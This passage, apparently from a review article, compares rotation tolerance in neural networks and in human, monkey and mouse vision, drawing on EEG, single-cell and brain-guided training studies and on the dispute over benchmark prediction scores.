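This is stronger evidence than equal accuracy on rotated animals because the effect appears for some tasks and not for others in both people and networks. The network's design alone also can't have produced it, since Dobs and colleagues had control networks with similar designs that lacked it. But the effect supports a shared cause, learning to identify individuals from mostly upright examples, and people and networks could respond to that cause with different features. To narrow this down, a researcher could use error consistency to check whether the faces that people find hardest upside down are also the hardest for the network. Agreement on single faces would be harder to explain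 by training alone.

### Looking for rotation tolerance in the brain

Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison. In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* (2026), Moerel and colleagues recorded signals from the scalps of 16 people as they viewed 60 objects at eight angles. They trained a program to identify the object from the signals at seven angles and tested it on the eighth. The program could succeed only if the signals had something in common across angles. For comparison, they also trained and tested it on the same angle.

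With five pictures per second, the program could name objects from about 84 milliseconds after a picture appeared when the angle stayed the same, and from about 92 milliseconds when the angle was new. Its performance peaked at about 116 milliseconds for the same angle and 192 milliseconds for a new one. So some information common to all angles appears almost at once, but most of it comes later. An object's overall lightness stays the same when it turns, which could help the program without any real recognition. Moerel and colleagues therefore subtracted the contribution of simple visual features, estimated from the early layers of a network, and the signal that carried over to new angles still peaked at about 184 milliseconds.

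At 20 pictures per second, with a new picture every 50 milliseconds instead of every 200, tolerant information still appeared, but it was weaker and peaked at about 120 milliseconds, with no clear late peak. Moerel and colleagues suggest that the late peak depends on recurrent processing, which the next picture interrupts. They accept that a fast stream may also weaken the signals in general. The people were watching for a change at the centre of the screen and did not need to recognise the objects, so the signals may differ when someone is looking for an animal.

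The program also failed when it was trained on signals from one peak and tested on signals from the other. The brain seems to represent the same object in at least two ways within a fifth of a second. Comparing a network's representation of rotated objects with the brain's therefore requires specifying which pattern is meant, because the network may match the early one but not the later one. A network with a single forward pass is a more natural model of the early pattern.

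In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, Ratan Murty and Arun (2017) recorded from cells in the inferior temporal cortex, using changes in size, position and rotation that altered the image by equal amounts. The cells generalised more strongly and sooner across size and position than across rotation, whether in the picture plane or in depth. Deep networks showed a similar order, but simple image measurements did not.

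People's behaviour doesn't quite follow this order. Kheradpisheh and colleagues found that people had more trouble with changes of size than with in-plane rotation. However, they did not equate the two changes, and changing the size by up to 60% may alter a picture more than rotating it does. Cells and networks could also agree because rotation is harder for any system built from local filters, so similar orders of difficulty are consistent with a shared representation but don't require one.

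### Tuned and invariant at the same time

A brain area could discard an object's angle or keep it in a form that later areas can easily ignore (equivariance).

Suppose four neurons prefer an object at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and their activity for an upright object is (8, 3, 1, 3). If the group is equivariant, a quarter turn shifts the whole pattern by one place, to (3, 8, 3, 1). Each neuron's response changes, so each is tuned to the angle, but the total is 15 both times, so a later neuron that adds up the responses is invariant. If a quarter turn instead gives (5, 6, 2, 2), the total is still 15, but the pattern is not a shifted copy of the first. This second group has an invariant total without being equivariant, and a test of the total alone could not distinguish it from the first group.

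Hoeller, Zhong and colleagues (2025) released recordings from the visual cortex of three mice that were shown 2,760 images of 92 objects, each at 15 orientations and in two views. According to *Bridging tuning and invariance with equivariant neuronal representations*, an account of the mouse work, neurons in four visual areas were both tuned to rotation and partly invariant to it, and became more invariant in the higher areas. Common convolutional networks also became more invariant from layer to layer, but they were not equivariant to rotation. The networks and the mouse cortex are therefore the clearest case of similar tolerance with different representations.

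The result in mice may not extend fully to people. Mice see much less sharply than people do, and a study of monkeys conflicts with it. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) reports only weak evidence that the inferior temporal cortex is equivariant to the rotation of three-dimensional objects. Even the best-chosen part of the cells' activity was no more equivariant than a deep network or the pixels themselves. The results may differ because of the species, the brain area or the kind of rotation, since the objects shown to the monkeys turned in depth.

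Researchers can also search a brain for its own invariances, as Stretch-and-Squeeze does for networks. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a predictive model of mouse neurons to design pictures that differ from each other but drive the same neuron strongly, then tested them in living mice. Many of these neurons ignored shifts of a fine texture in one part of their field of view but required a fixed coarse pattern in the other. A list of standard transformations would not have included this combination. Finding the same invariances in a network's units would be much stronger evidence of shared representations than matching accuracy scores.

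### Changing the representation on purpose

All these comparisons are observational and only look for similarities between two systems. A stronger design is to change a network's representation and measure how its tolerance changes.

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks to classify pictures while also reproducing the activity those pictures would evoke in one region of the human visual system. They did this for seven regions and estimated the activity with models fitted to brain scans. Networks guided by later regions resisted adversarial attacks better than those guided by earlier ones. Networks guided by activity from the wrong pictures did no better than an ordinary network, so the gain depended on pairing each picture with the activity estimated for it.

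Shao and colleagues also trained networks with a standard penalty that makes a network's output change more smoothly as the picture changes. Some of these networks were about as smooth as the brain-guided ones but relied less on shape when shape and texture conflicted. Networks with similar smoothness could therefore have different representations, although a more brain-like representation did bring more robustness. The study tested tiny pixel changes, so it doesn't show whether the same guidance would help with rotated or grey pictures. Repeating the rotation tests on these networks would be a fairly direct way to find out.

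### The dispute over prediction scores

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a broader version of this criticism in 2022. Much of the evidence that networks are good models of human vision comes from how well they predict brain activity or behaviour on sets of photographs. Bowers and colleagues argue that this evidence is weak, because a network may predict well using features that only correlate, in photographs, with the ones people use. They prefer experiments that vary one factor at a time, and point out that networks fail to reproduce many findings from such experiments in psychology.

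An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron responds to round objects and a network unit responds to smooth ones. Among twenty photographs, eight of the ten round objects are smooth, and so are two of the ten angular ones. The correlation between the neuron and the unit is 0.6, which would look impressive on a benchmark. In an experiment with equal numbers of round smooth, round rough, angular smooth and angular rough objects, the correlation is zero. Stock photographs also mix up two features, because a subject in sharp focus is usually an animal.

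Not all of the published replies defended the existing scores. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network refutes only that network and helps to improve the next. They added that networks, unlike verbal theories, perform the task and make a prediction for any picture. James DiCarlo and colleagues, who defend the use of public benchmarks such as Brain-Score, complained that the critics offered no better model. They proposed adding more comparisons with people to the benchmarks, so that every network is tested on them.

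The metamer results partly support both sides. The five standard networks that Feather and colleagues tested first had placed 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark of neural prediction at the time, and all five failed the metamer test. Some changes that made metamers more recognisable did not improve the neural scores. So a high score had not singled out networks with human-like invariances, as Bowers and colleagues would expect. But the metamer test needs a model that takes in a picture and computes a response, so nobody could have run it on a verbal theory. The replies are right that networks are unusually easy to refute, but they give little reason to trust a network's high score before anyone has tried to refute it.

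The dispute over rotated, mirrored and grey pictures is about which pictures go into the test. Comparing accuracy at different angles is already controlled, since the experimenter changes only the angle. But the upright pictures may contain blurred backgrounds or man-made objects that reveal the answer at every angle.

### What a match, a mismatch and a shared failure support

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier it is if the representations are shared than if they are not. In terms of odds,

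odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if shared / chance of the result if not shared)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a network represents rotated objects as people do. The probabilities below are invented, and only their order matters.

| Result | Chance if shared | Chance if not shared | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
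| Equal losses on an easy, practised task | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Clearly unequal losses | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| The same specific failure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |

Equal tolerance is only weak evidence of shared representations, because an easy task and training on rotated pictures make a match likely anyway. A match does show that the network's features are sufficient for the task, as Jérémie and Perrinet's result does for finding animals at any angle. It would be stronger evidence of shared representations if it held for categories without that training, at accuracies well below the maximum, and with many possible answers.

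A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, but it shows only that the network as trained is not a complete model of what people do, provided that black corners or unequal answer choices did not cause it. It doesn't show that the network's inner representation is wrong. VGG16 lost far less accuracy under rotation once it had a last layer trained on altered pictures, although its filters had not changed, so the mismatch was in how the network used its features.

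A shared failure is the most informative of the three when it is specific and the picture has lost no information, as with upside-down faces. It suggests a common pressure on people and networks, and comparisons with control networks show which part of training supplies it. Finer tests are needed to tell whether people and networks also share a representation, such as whether both fail on the same faces and whether people still recognise the pictures that the network can't tell apart.
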